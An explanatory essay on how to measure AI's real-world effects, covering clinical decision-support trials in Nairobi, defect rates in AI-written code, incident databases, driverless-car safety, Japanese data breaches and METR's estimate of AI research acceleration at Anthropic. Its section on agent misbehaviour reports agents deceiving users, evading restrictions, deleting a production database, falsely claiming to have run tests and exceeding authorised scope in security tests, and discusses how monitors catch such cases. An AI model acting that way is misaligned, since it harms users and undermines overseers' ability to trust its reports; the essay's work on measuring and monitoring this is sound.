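In general practice there is often no biopsy or similar test to confirm a diagnosis, so researchers have to ask other doctors whether it was right. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) did this at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red signal before continuing.

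Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult, so clinicians couldn't reserve it for particular patients. The study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians in early 2025. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing whether the clinician had AI Consult.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 22% to 41% |
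| Choosing tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement usually makes a real difference look smaller, so it is unlikely to explain the benefit.

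A bigger concern is that AI Consult changed what clinicians wrote in their notes. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with AI and 490 without. A clinician who asks about a patient's allergies but doesn't write down the answer may appear to have made an error. If AI prompts her to write it down, the recorded error disappears although the patient gets the same care. Penda also tracked how often clinicians left a red signal unresolved and showed them how they ranked against colleagues, which gave them another reason to improve their notes. Recorded errors fell most in history-taking, where the rating depends most directly on what the clinician wrote down.

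Some of the improvement may still be real. Raters also found fewer wrong prescriptions, and that drop is harder to explain by longer notes. Visits took longer with AI (16.4 minutes against 13.0), and the extra time may have helped.

When OpenAI models rated the same notes, the measured reduction in treatment errors was larger, at 19–22%. This adds little independent support, because clinicians had been revising their notes in response to one OpenAI model, and other models from the same company might well rate the revised notes favorably. Korom and colleagues mention a similar concern. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

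Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of quality. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for care elsewhere (8% compared with 12%), perhaps because they had wanted the medicines.

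A later trial at Penda made patients' health its main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% of those without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the margin of error runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 of the AI patients and 401 of the others.

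Reviewers again rated the AI group's notes higher, including for diagnosis and treatment plans, but the tool did not clearly improve patients' health. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that its effect was somewhere between 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients and 1 more. It may still have a useful benefit, but better notes are not enough to establish that.

### Bugs and incidents per code change

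Companies that sell tools for reviewing code or monitoring software often publish figures on the quality of AI-written code, based on their customers' records. Suppose one reports that AI-written pull requests contain 60% more defects than handwritten ones. The company may have more data than any academic study, but its figure still needs testing, because reporting more defects helps sell its product and outsiders usually can't check the records. A company that sells a coding assistant has the opposite incentive, so its figures need testing too.

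Part of the increase may come from larger changes. At the company that set out to double its output, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. If every line were equally likely to have a defect, a pull request of the new size would have 74% more defects than one of the old size. A 60% rise would then mean slightly fewer defects per line.

Whether to compare only pull requests of equal size depends on why the sizes differ. If AI uses 61 lines for a job that a person would do in 35, size is a mediator, and adjusting for it would hide part of AI's effect. If people use AI to take on larger jobs, the adjustment makes more sense. Readers can't tell which has happened from line counts alone.

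The choice of denominator can even reverse the result. These are an invented firm's records for the quarters before and after it adopted AI.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1,000 | 1,500 | +50% |
| Lines changed | 50,000 | 120,000 | +140% |
| Finished features | 50 | 60 | +20% |
| Incidents | 20 | 36 | +80% |
| Incidents per 100 pull requests | 2.0 | 2.4 | +20% |
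| Incidents per 1,000 lines | 0.40 | 0.30 | −25% |
| Incidents per feature | 0.40 | 0.60 | +50% |

A vendor could truthfully report that incidents rose by 80%, 50% or 20%, or fell by 25%, depending on the measure. Counting incidents per line makes a tool that writes long-winded code look better. Incidents per feature are closest to what the firm wants to know, because they compare harm with finished work, but features vary in size and are hard to count. The firm's customers care about the total, since they experience 36 incidents instead of 20.

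Automated reviewers add detection bias. A vendor's count of "issues" may be a count of comments by its own tool, which can include style as well as real bugs. A firm that starts using such a tool at the same time as an AI coding assistant will record more issues even if its code hasn't changed. It may also have fewer incidents later, because developers fix the bugs before release. A rise in issues at review is therefore weak evidence that users are worse off.

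Errors can also go unrecorded. At the company with the doubling target, the share of changes later reversed didn't rise, but a team reverses only the changes it knows are bad. Defect counts miss slower damage, such as the rise in code complexity in projects that adopted Cursor.

The choice of cases matters here as much as in breast screening, since developers may give AI mostly routine fixes or mostly large new features. Researchers may also miscount AI code as handwritten. Pull requests opened by an agent are easy to identify, but code from autocomplete may have no label. If AI code has more defects, these errors will make the difference look smaller than it is.

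A firm could get a better estimate by copying two features of the Penda study. It could randomly decide which tasks developers may use AI on, then have reviewers look for defects in a random sample of the finished work without knowing how it was written. Reviewers would look equally hard at both groups of tasks, though they would still miss some bugs and might recognise AI's style.

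## Counting safety incidents

Reviewers can check a random sample of one firm's code for bugs, but nobody can take a random sample of everything people do with AI and check it for harm. Researchers instead count the incidents that come to light through news reports, regulators' files or posts on social media. Any such count depends on four things:

**recorded incidents = exposure × true rate × share detected × share reported**

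Exposure is the amount of use, such as miles driven or sessions with an AI agent. People usually want to know the true rate, which is the number of incidents per unit of use. Someone has to notice an incident before anyone can report it, and a change in either detection or reporting alters the count, as it does with bugs and cancers.

Suppose reports of harm from a chatbot double in a year. Over the same year, its use quadruples, and growing interest from journalists puts a larger share of incidents on record.

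| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Share of incidents on record | 10% | 15% |
| Actual incidents | 1,000 | 1,333 |
| Uses | 10 million | 40 million |
| Incidents per million uses | 100 | 33 |

The true rate has fallen by two thirds, although the chatbot now causes a third more incidents in total. This result depends heavily on the share of incidents that get reported, which is the figure people are least likely to know. If that share had fallen from 10% to 5%, the same 200 reports would mean 4,000 incidents and no change in the rate.

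The number of reported incidents can also stay flat while the actual number rises. Suppose newspapers report 100 scams that used videos from an AI tool in each of two years, while the number of videos made with the tool doubles. In the first year newspapers cover 20% of these scams, but by the second year the scams are no longer news and newspapers cover only 5%. The number of scams has then risen from 500 to 2,000, and the rate per video has doubled.

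### Two public databases

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, is a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. People submit reports, mostly press articles, and editors decide whether AI was involved enough for the case to count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. It warns that the database overrepresents English-language media and prominent cases.

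The same report includes a survey of organisations, in which the share that had experienced an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. These figures are closer to a rate than the database's total is, because they count incidents per organisation, but each organisation may also have been using more AI.

Some of the growth in the database comes from the editors' own choices. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 entries added from May to July 2026, up from 109 in the roundup for the previous three months. At least 15 of the 148 concern politics or media in Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton, an editor of the database, had noticed fake videos around an election there and searched back through the local press. Other entries describe old events, including a wrongful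 arrest in 2021. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred.

Counts can also mislead when categories change between reports. The earlier roundup lists 7 failures by agents and other software tools, and 5 entries in a separate category for cybersecurity and misuse, for a total of 12. The later one has a single category, "agentic systems, cybersecurity, and operational misuse", with 11 entries. The number therefore fell by one, although comparing 7 with 11 would suggest a rise of more than half.

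The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger, automated database. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort summaries of about 1,000 AI-related news events a day into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The AI Index reports 435 incidents for January 2026, the highest monthly count up to then. The OECD changed its method in November 2024 and is still reclassifying older entries, so differences between counts before and after that date may partly reflect the change in method.

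By early December 2026, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards. The hazards listed for 1 December include a forecast that advanced AI could make asset prices collapse and a plan to put a data centre in orbit. The monitor appears to count a cyberattack on the Canadian government twice, once by itself and once together with a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network. Other entries undercount incidents. In August, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) recorded a report of more than 300 separate incidents as a single entry.

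The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Dividing the number of incidents by the amount of AI news helps remove swings in journalists' interest, but it doesn't give a rate of harm per use. If newspapers publish more stories about AI companies' stock prices, the share of stories about incidents will fall even if AI is harming people as often as before.

### How well press reports track real events

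For self-driving cars, researchers can check a news-based database against better records. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these collision reports with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025.

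Companies reported as many as 22 collisions in a month, while the database never had more than 4 incidents in a month. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reports didn't produce a statistically significant match either. The database was close to useless for telling whether collisions were rising or falling, though it may still be a good archive of notable failures.

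Late reports also make recent months look safer than they were. In the self-driving data, reports arrived an average of 170 days after the event. An analyst who compares this quarter with the same quarter last year is comparing an incomplete count with a nearly complete one.

Abraham and colleagues also divided incidents by mileage for December 2020 to November 2024. The number of incidents was flat, while the rate per million miles fell gradually. They take this as a sign that growth in driving, rather than growing danger, explains the number of incidents. That is plausible, but the fall in the rate could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

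### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driverless cars have better safety data than any other widely used AI system, because their operators record every mile and US regulators require them to report crashes. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, passed 200 million miles without a human driver in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The paper also summarises two comparisons with human drivers, one of crashes and one of insurance claims.

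| Waymo miles | Outcome | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Crashes with any reported injury | Adjusted crash records | −80% |
| 7.1 million | Crashes reported to the police | Adjusted crash records | −55% |
| 25.3 million | Property-damage claims | All drivers | −88% |
| 25.3 million | Bodily-injury claims | All drivers | −92% |
| 25.3 million | Property-damage claims | Drivers of the newest cars | −86% |
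| 25.3 million | Bodily-injury claims | Drivers of the newest cars | −90% |

A later study by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo extended the crash comparison to 56.7 million miles and split it into eleven types of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

Most of the work in these studies goes into estimating the human benchmark. The simplest benchmark is the US average, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts at about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, based on 6.7 million crashes and 3.2 trillion miles a year. This figure counts a collision between two cars as one crash but includes both cars' mileage. A study of one company's fleet counts each time one of its cars crashes, so the human figure has to count crashed vehicles too. If the average crash involved 1.8 vehicles, the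 human rate would be about 3.8 crashed vehicles per million miles.

The national average also includes long drives on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than on city streets. Comparing a city robotaxi with that average would therefore make the robotaxi look worse than it is. The 7.1-million-mile study adjusts for the type of road and vehicle, and the insurance study calibrates its benchmark to the postcodes where Waymo drives.

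Another adjustment is for human crashes that nobody reports. Waymo has to report even minor crashes to the regulator, but two drivers who scrape bumpers may just drive away. Suppose a driverless fleet reports all its crashes, at 3 per million miles, and police records show 2 per million for human drivers. If the police record half of human crashes, the true human rate is 4 and the fleet's rate is 25% lower. If they record 80%, the human rate is 2.5 and the fleet's is 20% higher. The result of a comparison that includes minor crashes can therefore depend on an estimate of how many human crashes go unreported. Injury crashes are a better basis for comparison because people are more likely to report them.

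The exact size of Waymo's advantage is uncertain. Waymo's own researchers produced the main crash comparisons. These match driving by area and road type but not by hour, weather or particular street, and a company can suspend its service in a storm while people keep driving. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a city deciding whether to replace professional taxi drivers would need a comparison with those professionals.

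A different limitation of insurance claims is that they mostly measure crashes for which the insured vehicle might be to blame, because other people file them against it. If a robotaxi brakes unexpectedly and gets hit from behind, there may never be a claim against it. This could partly explain why claims fell by more than police-reported crashes did. But better vehicles explain little of the reduction in claims, since it is only two percentage points smaller when Waymo is compared with the newest cars.

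The errors these objections describe would have to be very large to explain the whole difference in injuries. If there were no real reduction, the human benchmark would have to be five times the true rate to show an 80% reduction. It would have to be 2.2 times the true rate to show the 55% reduction in police-reported crashes, which is still a large error but easier to imagine. The insurance study used different records and a different benchmark and also found a large advantage. The evidence is therefore strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do in the places where they drive, though the exact percentage is less certain.

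*Where ADS Crashes Differ* provides a separate check that needs no mileage data, by comparing the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers. If a driverless car avoids intersection crashes especially well, these should make up a smaller share of its crashes, whatever distance it has driven. The paper finds that its results agree in direction with those of Kusano and colleagues. The method covers every company that reports crashes, but it can't show whether any company's cars are safer overall than human drivers, because halving every type of crash would leave the mix unchanged.

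Crash rates also leave out failures that aren't crashes. Atherton's roundup includes reports of a Waymo car that obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, and another that drove onto a flooded road and was swept away. Researchers can't compare how often Waymo cars and human drivers block ambulances, because they have no benchmark for human drivers.

### Driver assistance on easier roads

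Driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises, are much harder to evaluate. Drivers tend to switch them on where driving is easy, which creates the same problem as giving AI the easy mammograms.

Suppose people have 1 crash per million miles on motorways and 4 in cities, and the assistance system makes no difference to either.

| | Motorway miles | City miles | Crashes per million miles |
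|---|---|---|---|
| With assistance | 90% | 10% | 1.3 |
| Without assistance | 30% | 70% | 3.1 |

The driving system appears to prevent 58% of crashes when motorway miles are compared with miles on other roads. Comparing motorway miles only with other motorway miles would remove this error, but drivers would still affect the result by switching the system off in heavy rain or taking over when they see trouble ahead. An analyst also has to decide whether the system or the driver is responsible for a crash five seconds after the driver takes over, and the choice can change the result.

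Raw counts can make the same systems look dangerous instead. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* notes that most US crash reports for driver assistance involve Teslas, and attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile. If two manufacturers' systems are equally safe, the one with ten times as many cars on the road will have about ten times as many crashes. The gap in reported crashes may be even larger if its cars automatically detect and transmit more of them.

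### Cyberattacks that may involve AI

With cars, it is at least clear which vehicle was driving itself. With cyberattacks, investigators often can't tell whether the attacker used AI.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access to personal data in the first 16 days of October 2026, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September. The daily average rose about fivefold, from 10 to 52. Nippon.com says that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of attackers with AI tools, but gives no number.

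Companies in Japan must report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, so the share of known breaches that get reported is probably steadier than the share covered in the news. However, the share of breaches that companies detect may still vary. A company that reads about a wave of attacks may search its own systems, find a break-in from August, and report it in October.

One attack can also produce many reports. On 13 November, an attack on a single marketing service, KARTE, led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company filed a report, that attack alone would produce more reports than the 2,094 the regulator received from April to mid-October. Yet the private survey that Jiji Press describes counted only 237 breaches in all of November, so it can't have counted each affected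 company separately. Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026) reports 193 incidents in October, up 138% from September. The October rise was therefore either about 2.4-fold or about fivefold, depending on the source.

In an earlier jump in Japan, reports of all kinds of personal data breaches by businesses rose by 57% in the year to March 2025, and the regulator attributed the increase to a break-in at one supplier of personnel software, The Japan Times reported. A sudden rise in reports therefore doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause.

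Even a reliable total would not show how many breaches AI caused. That number is

**breaches caused by AI = all breaches × share in which attackers used AI × share of those that would not have happened without it**

Suppose attackers used AI in 70% of the 830 breaches, and a quarter of those attacks would have failed without it. AI then caused about 145 of the breaches. If the shares are 90% and 80%, it caused about 598. The share that would have failed without AI is especially hard to estimate, because an attacker without AI might still have broken in a week later. Investigators who have just read about AI-powered attacks may also be quicker to suspect one, which could raise the estimate of how many attackers used AI.

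The surge across hundreds of companies suggests that something changed in October, and AI making attacks easier is a plausible cause. Better evidence would come from investigating random samples of breaches from before and after the surge and checking both for the same traces of AI.

The number of breaches is also a poor guide to the amount of harm. Of the 830 reports in early October, 588 each involved fewer than 100,000 people, while four involved more than 10 million. The total of 260 million people affected since April is about twice Japan's population because it counts many people more than once. According to Xinhua, the total also leaves out financial and telecommunications companies.

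### Misbehaviour by AI agents

Counts of misbehaviour by AI agents are hard to interpret because the amount of use is unknown and incidents may go undetected. The Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute, collects public posts on X from people who say that agents ignored their instructions, deceived them or got around restrictions. It recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026).

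The Observatory cautions that its count depends on how widely people use AI and how willing they are to post about problems (InternetUA, *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць*, 2026). People rarely post about sessions in which an agent did as it was told, so the posts can't show what share of sessions go wrong. If use of agents had also doubled between June and July, the rate would be unchanged. It seems unlikely that use grew that fast, but the count can also rise because one widely shared story prompts many people to post their own.

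The Observatory also found that a larger share of the incidents had serious consequences. Growth in use alone wouldn't raise this share, because exposure cancels out, as it does in the comparison of crash types. But the share would rise if people gave agents more access to their files and accounts, or if they lost interest in posting about minor failures.

Some failures are also much easier to notice than others. Atherton's earlier roundup includes an agent that reportedly deleted a company's production database while working on another task. A company will almost certainly notice a deleted database, but an agent's false claim that it ran a test may go unnoticed for months. A collection of users' complaints will therefore overrepresent the obvious failures.

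An AI company knows how many sessions its agents ran, so it could publish the number of incidents per million sessions instead of only a count. That rate would still depend on how hard the company looked for incidents. Suppose agents run 1 million sessions a month and misbehave in 1,000 of them. If the company relies on complaints and users report 2% of cases, it records 20. If it then switches to a monitor that checks half the sessions and catches 80% of the misbehaviour in them, it records 400. The recorded rate has risen from 20 to 400 per million although the agents haven't changed.

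The monitor will also raise false alarms. If it flags 0.5% of the harmless sessions it checks, that adds about 2,500 false flags to the 400 correct ones, so only about one flag in seven is a real incident. Two companies with identical agents could therefore report very different rates if one publishes flags and the other publishes confirmed cases.

The company could estimate a rate that doesn't depend on users' complaints by having people review a random sample of sessions. If they find 10 cases in 10,000 sessions, the estimated rate is 1,000 per million, with a 95% confidence interval of about 480 to 1,840. Repeating the review each month with the same definition would show whether the rate was changing, as long as the reviewers stayed equally good at spotting misbehaviour.

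Where an incident happened also affects how to count it. In the summer of 2026, AI developers and the AI Security Institute disclosed cases in which models went beyond their authorised scope during cybersecurity tests. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the public accounts indicate that none of these cases happened in ordinary commercial use, and that the tests had reduced safeguards or permissive conditions. The right denominator for these cases is the number of such tests. Dividing them by the number of customer sessions would give a misleadingly low rate, and adding them to customer incidents would make everyday use look more dangerous than the evidence shows.

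### What zero incidents can show

A company may report that its system has had no incidents at all. If the true rate is p per use and uses are independent, the chance of seeing none in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that gives this result 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

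**upper limit on the rate ≈ 3 / n**

If a tool has been used n times without an incident, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its true incident rate at about 3/n. After 10,000 uses without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If a company expands to 10 million uses a month, that rate would produce 3,000 incidents a month.

The rule holds only if people notice and report every incident. If they notice and report only a fifth, the limit becomes 3 / (0.2 × n), or 15 in 10,000 for 10,000 uses. Abraham and colleagues similarly label periods without recorded incidents "No Evidenced Occurrence", which they define as an absence of evidence rather than evidence of safety. The uses also have to be independent and resemble future ones. Ten thousand sessions at one cautious bank are weaker evidence about use by the public than ten thousand sessions with different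 people.

Estimating the rate of a rare harm precisely takes a lot of exposure. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives the US rate of fatal crashes as 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet covered 200 million miles, the distance Waymo had reached by February 2026, without a fatal crash, the upper limit on its rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles. That wouldn't establish that it had fewer fatal crashes per mile than the average driver. To do so, it would need about 210 to 270 million miles without one, depending on which US rate is used. A single fatal crash would raise the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of miles driven, so the fleet would need over 50% more miles.

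### Severe events that have not happened yet

The number of minor incidents can be a poor guide to the risk of severe ones, because the ratio between them can change. In the 7.1-million-mile study, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 20% of the human rate, while its rate of police-reported crashes was 45% of the human rate. Estimating Waymo's injury crashes from its police-reported crashes, using the human ratio between the two, would therefore have given more than twice the actual number.

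The error could go the other way with other systems. A human driver's mistake usually affects one car, but thousands of driverless cars may run the same software and depend on the same servers. Atherton's earlier roundup includes a system failure in Wuhan, China, that reportedly stopped several Baidu robotaxis in traffic at once. Years of data on separate crashes would be little help in estimating how often a whole fleet will fail together.

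A rare type of failure can also account for most of the expected harm without appearing in the record. Suppose a system causes 1,000 minor incidents a year, each of which harms one person, and also has a 1% chance each year of a failure that harms a million people. The expected harm is 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 11,000 people a year. But there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without the large failure, and the record will then show 1,000 people harmed a year, less than a tenth of the expected harm. Ten years without a large failure only rule out, at 95% confidence, a yearly chance of one above about 26%.

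Past incidents are still useful when minor and severe events have the same cause. An agent that sometimes deletes the wrong file might one day delete the wrong database, and fixing the first problem may prevent the second. Past incidents are much less useful for harms that today's systems cannot cause. If no model so far could carry out a particular kind of attack, a decade without one is no evidence of how safe the first capable model will be. The relevant exposure begins with that model's release, however much its predecessors were used.

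## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

The claim that AI now speeds up its own development concerns a handful of companies, and the most detailed evidence comes from one of them, Anthropic. This evidence is narrower than incident counts, which cover many cars, companies or users.

Researcher uplift is different from research acceleration. Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's effective work. Acceleration is the current pace of AI capability progress divided by an earlier pace. If AI lets a researcher code an experiment in an hour instead of a day, her uplift may be large, but the company gains less if the experiment then waits a week for chips. A company can also accelerate without any uplift by hiring more people.

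Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic's research would have gone in 2026 without AI, and no other company provides a good comparison. Its main competitors also use AI in their research, so difference-in-differences would show only how much more AI had helped Anthropic than it had helped them. If AI had doubled every company's pace, the estimate would be zero.

That leaves a comparison with Anthropic's own past, but much besides its use of AI has changed since then. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on compute (computing power) and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts its revenue growth at about tenfold a year.

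### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to measure research acceleration at an AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the team had no access to the unreleased models and did not ask to try them.

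The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

| | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
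| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would surprise it |

The interval in the first row is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The range in the second row comes largely from assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. These assumptions matter because an index of ability has no natural unit. Going from 150 to 160 may be a bigger or smaller improvement than going from 140 to 150, and an analyst has to decide how the two compare before saying whether progress has sped up.

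Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for why the estimate drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 would be a poor guide to Anthropic's own progress.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without AI it would be only about 1.15 times the earlier pace if the contributions multiply, or 1.2 times if they add. METR called the guess substantially uncertain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff did not agree on it.

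Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these judgements, because Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did this to avoid speeding up other developers. METR could still disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full version might not settle the matter.

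Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR had not reached a conclusion on this. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. These disclosures help readers judge METR's independence but don't supply the missing figures.

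### What else changed in late 2025

METR's comparison is an interrupted time series, which extends an earlier trend past some date and measures how far later results depart from it. In its simplest form,

**score = a + b × time + c × time since the break**

where a is the starting score, b is the earlier pace and c is the change in pace. The acceleration is (b + c) ÷ b. If an index rose by 10 points a year before the break and by 19 afterwards, the acceleration is 1.9. If the true earlier pace was 13 points a year and the data understated it, the acceleration is only 19 ÷ 13, or about 1.5. This is why METR lists an unusually slow earlier period among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

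It can also be hard to tell a lasting change of pace from a single jump. Suppose one unusually large model adds 9 points, after which the index goes back to rising by 10 a year. The index again rises 19 points in the first year, but only 10 in the next. The best evidence for telling the two apart comes from models that came after the jump, and many of Anthropic's were unreleased. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change look more plausible.

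When unreleased models are included, inconsistent dating can distort the trend. If an analyst dated older models by public release and newer ones by first use inside the company, the newer ones would seem to arrive sooner and progress would appear to speed up. METR had the date on which each unreleased model became available to most employees, which helps put all the models on one timeline.

Even a well-measured break doesn't identify its cause. A regulator set the date of Italy's ChatGPT ban, but Anthropic's researchers took up AI gradually, so no outside event marks when its effect should begin. Anything else that changed around October 2025 could have contributed to the break. METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share grew later.

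A new kind of model can speed up AI progress even if people did nearly all the research that led to it. The essay *METR Time Horizons* notes that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

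METR was confident it could rule out faster growth in training compute as an alternative cause. Hiring is harder to rule out. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher named it as probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and now tried far more of them with AI's help. Both researchers could be right, but fifteen interviews can't establish how much each factor contributed.

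### The objection about computing power

Trying more ideas takes more compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR credited AI with gains that came partly from extra compute for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use compute for many smaller tests before they train a final model.

Tadepalli uses a formula that Ryan Greenblatt set out in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

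**pace of software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × compute^0.45**

The model is a Cobb–Douglas function, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labour is the effective amount of research work, including whatever AI adds, and compute is the computing power available for experiments. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. Doubling labour alone multiplies the pace by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, and doubling compute alone multiplies it by 2^0.45, or about 1.37.

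When AI makes a company's researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so extra compute becomes more valuable. In this formula, the gain from one more unit of compute is proportional to (labour ÷ compute)^0.55. If AI multiplies labour by K, and the price of compute and the value of progress stay the same, the company benefits from buying more until its compute has also grown by a factor of K. The total gain is then K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. Labour supplies 55% of it and compute 45%, measured in logarithms so that the shares add up.

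Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR credited to AI. For a pace that has doubled, the figures work out as follows.

| Cause | Multiplies the pace by | Share of the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes researchers more productive | 1.36 | 44% |
| More compute for experiments | 1.28 | 36% |
| Everything else | 1.15 | 20% |
| All together | 2.00 | 100% |

AI's share falls from 80% to 44%, but this result depends on the exponents. Greenblatt considers it somewhat plausible that the exponents are 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, which would put AI's share at 56%, or the reverse, which would put it at 24%. In reply to the suggestion that labour's exponent might be as high as 0.9, Tadepalli cites Epoch AI's estimates that AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute. In a Cobb–Douglas model, a company that spends its money well divides its budget in proportion to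 the exponents, so these estimates make a very high exponent for labour unlikely.

AI also accounts for more of the combined gain if each extra chip costs more than the last, because the company then buys fewer. Tadepalli calculates that AI's part would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling, or if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal increase in compute, which Tadepalli thinks very unlikely a year after the acceleration began. If labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes, AI's part stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold.

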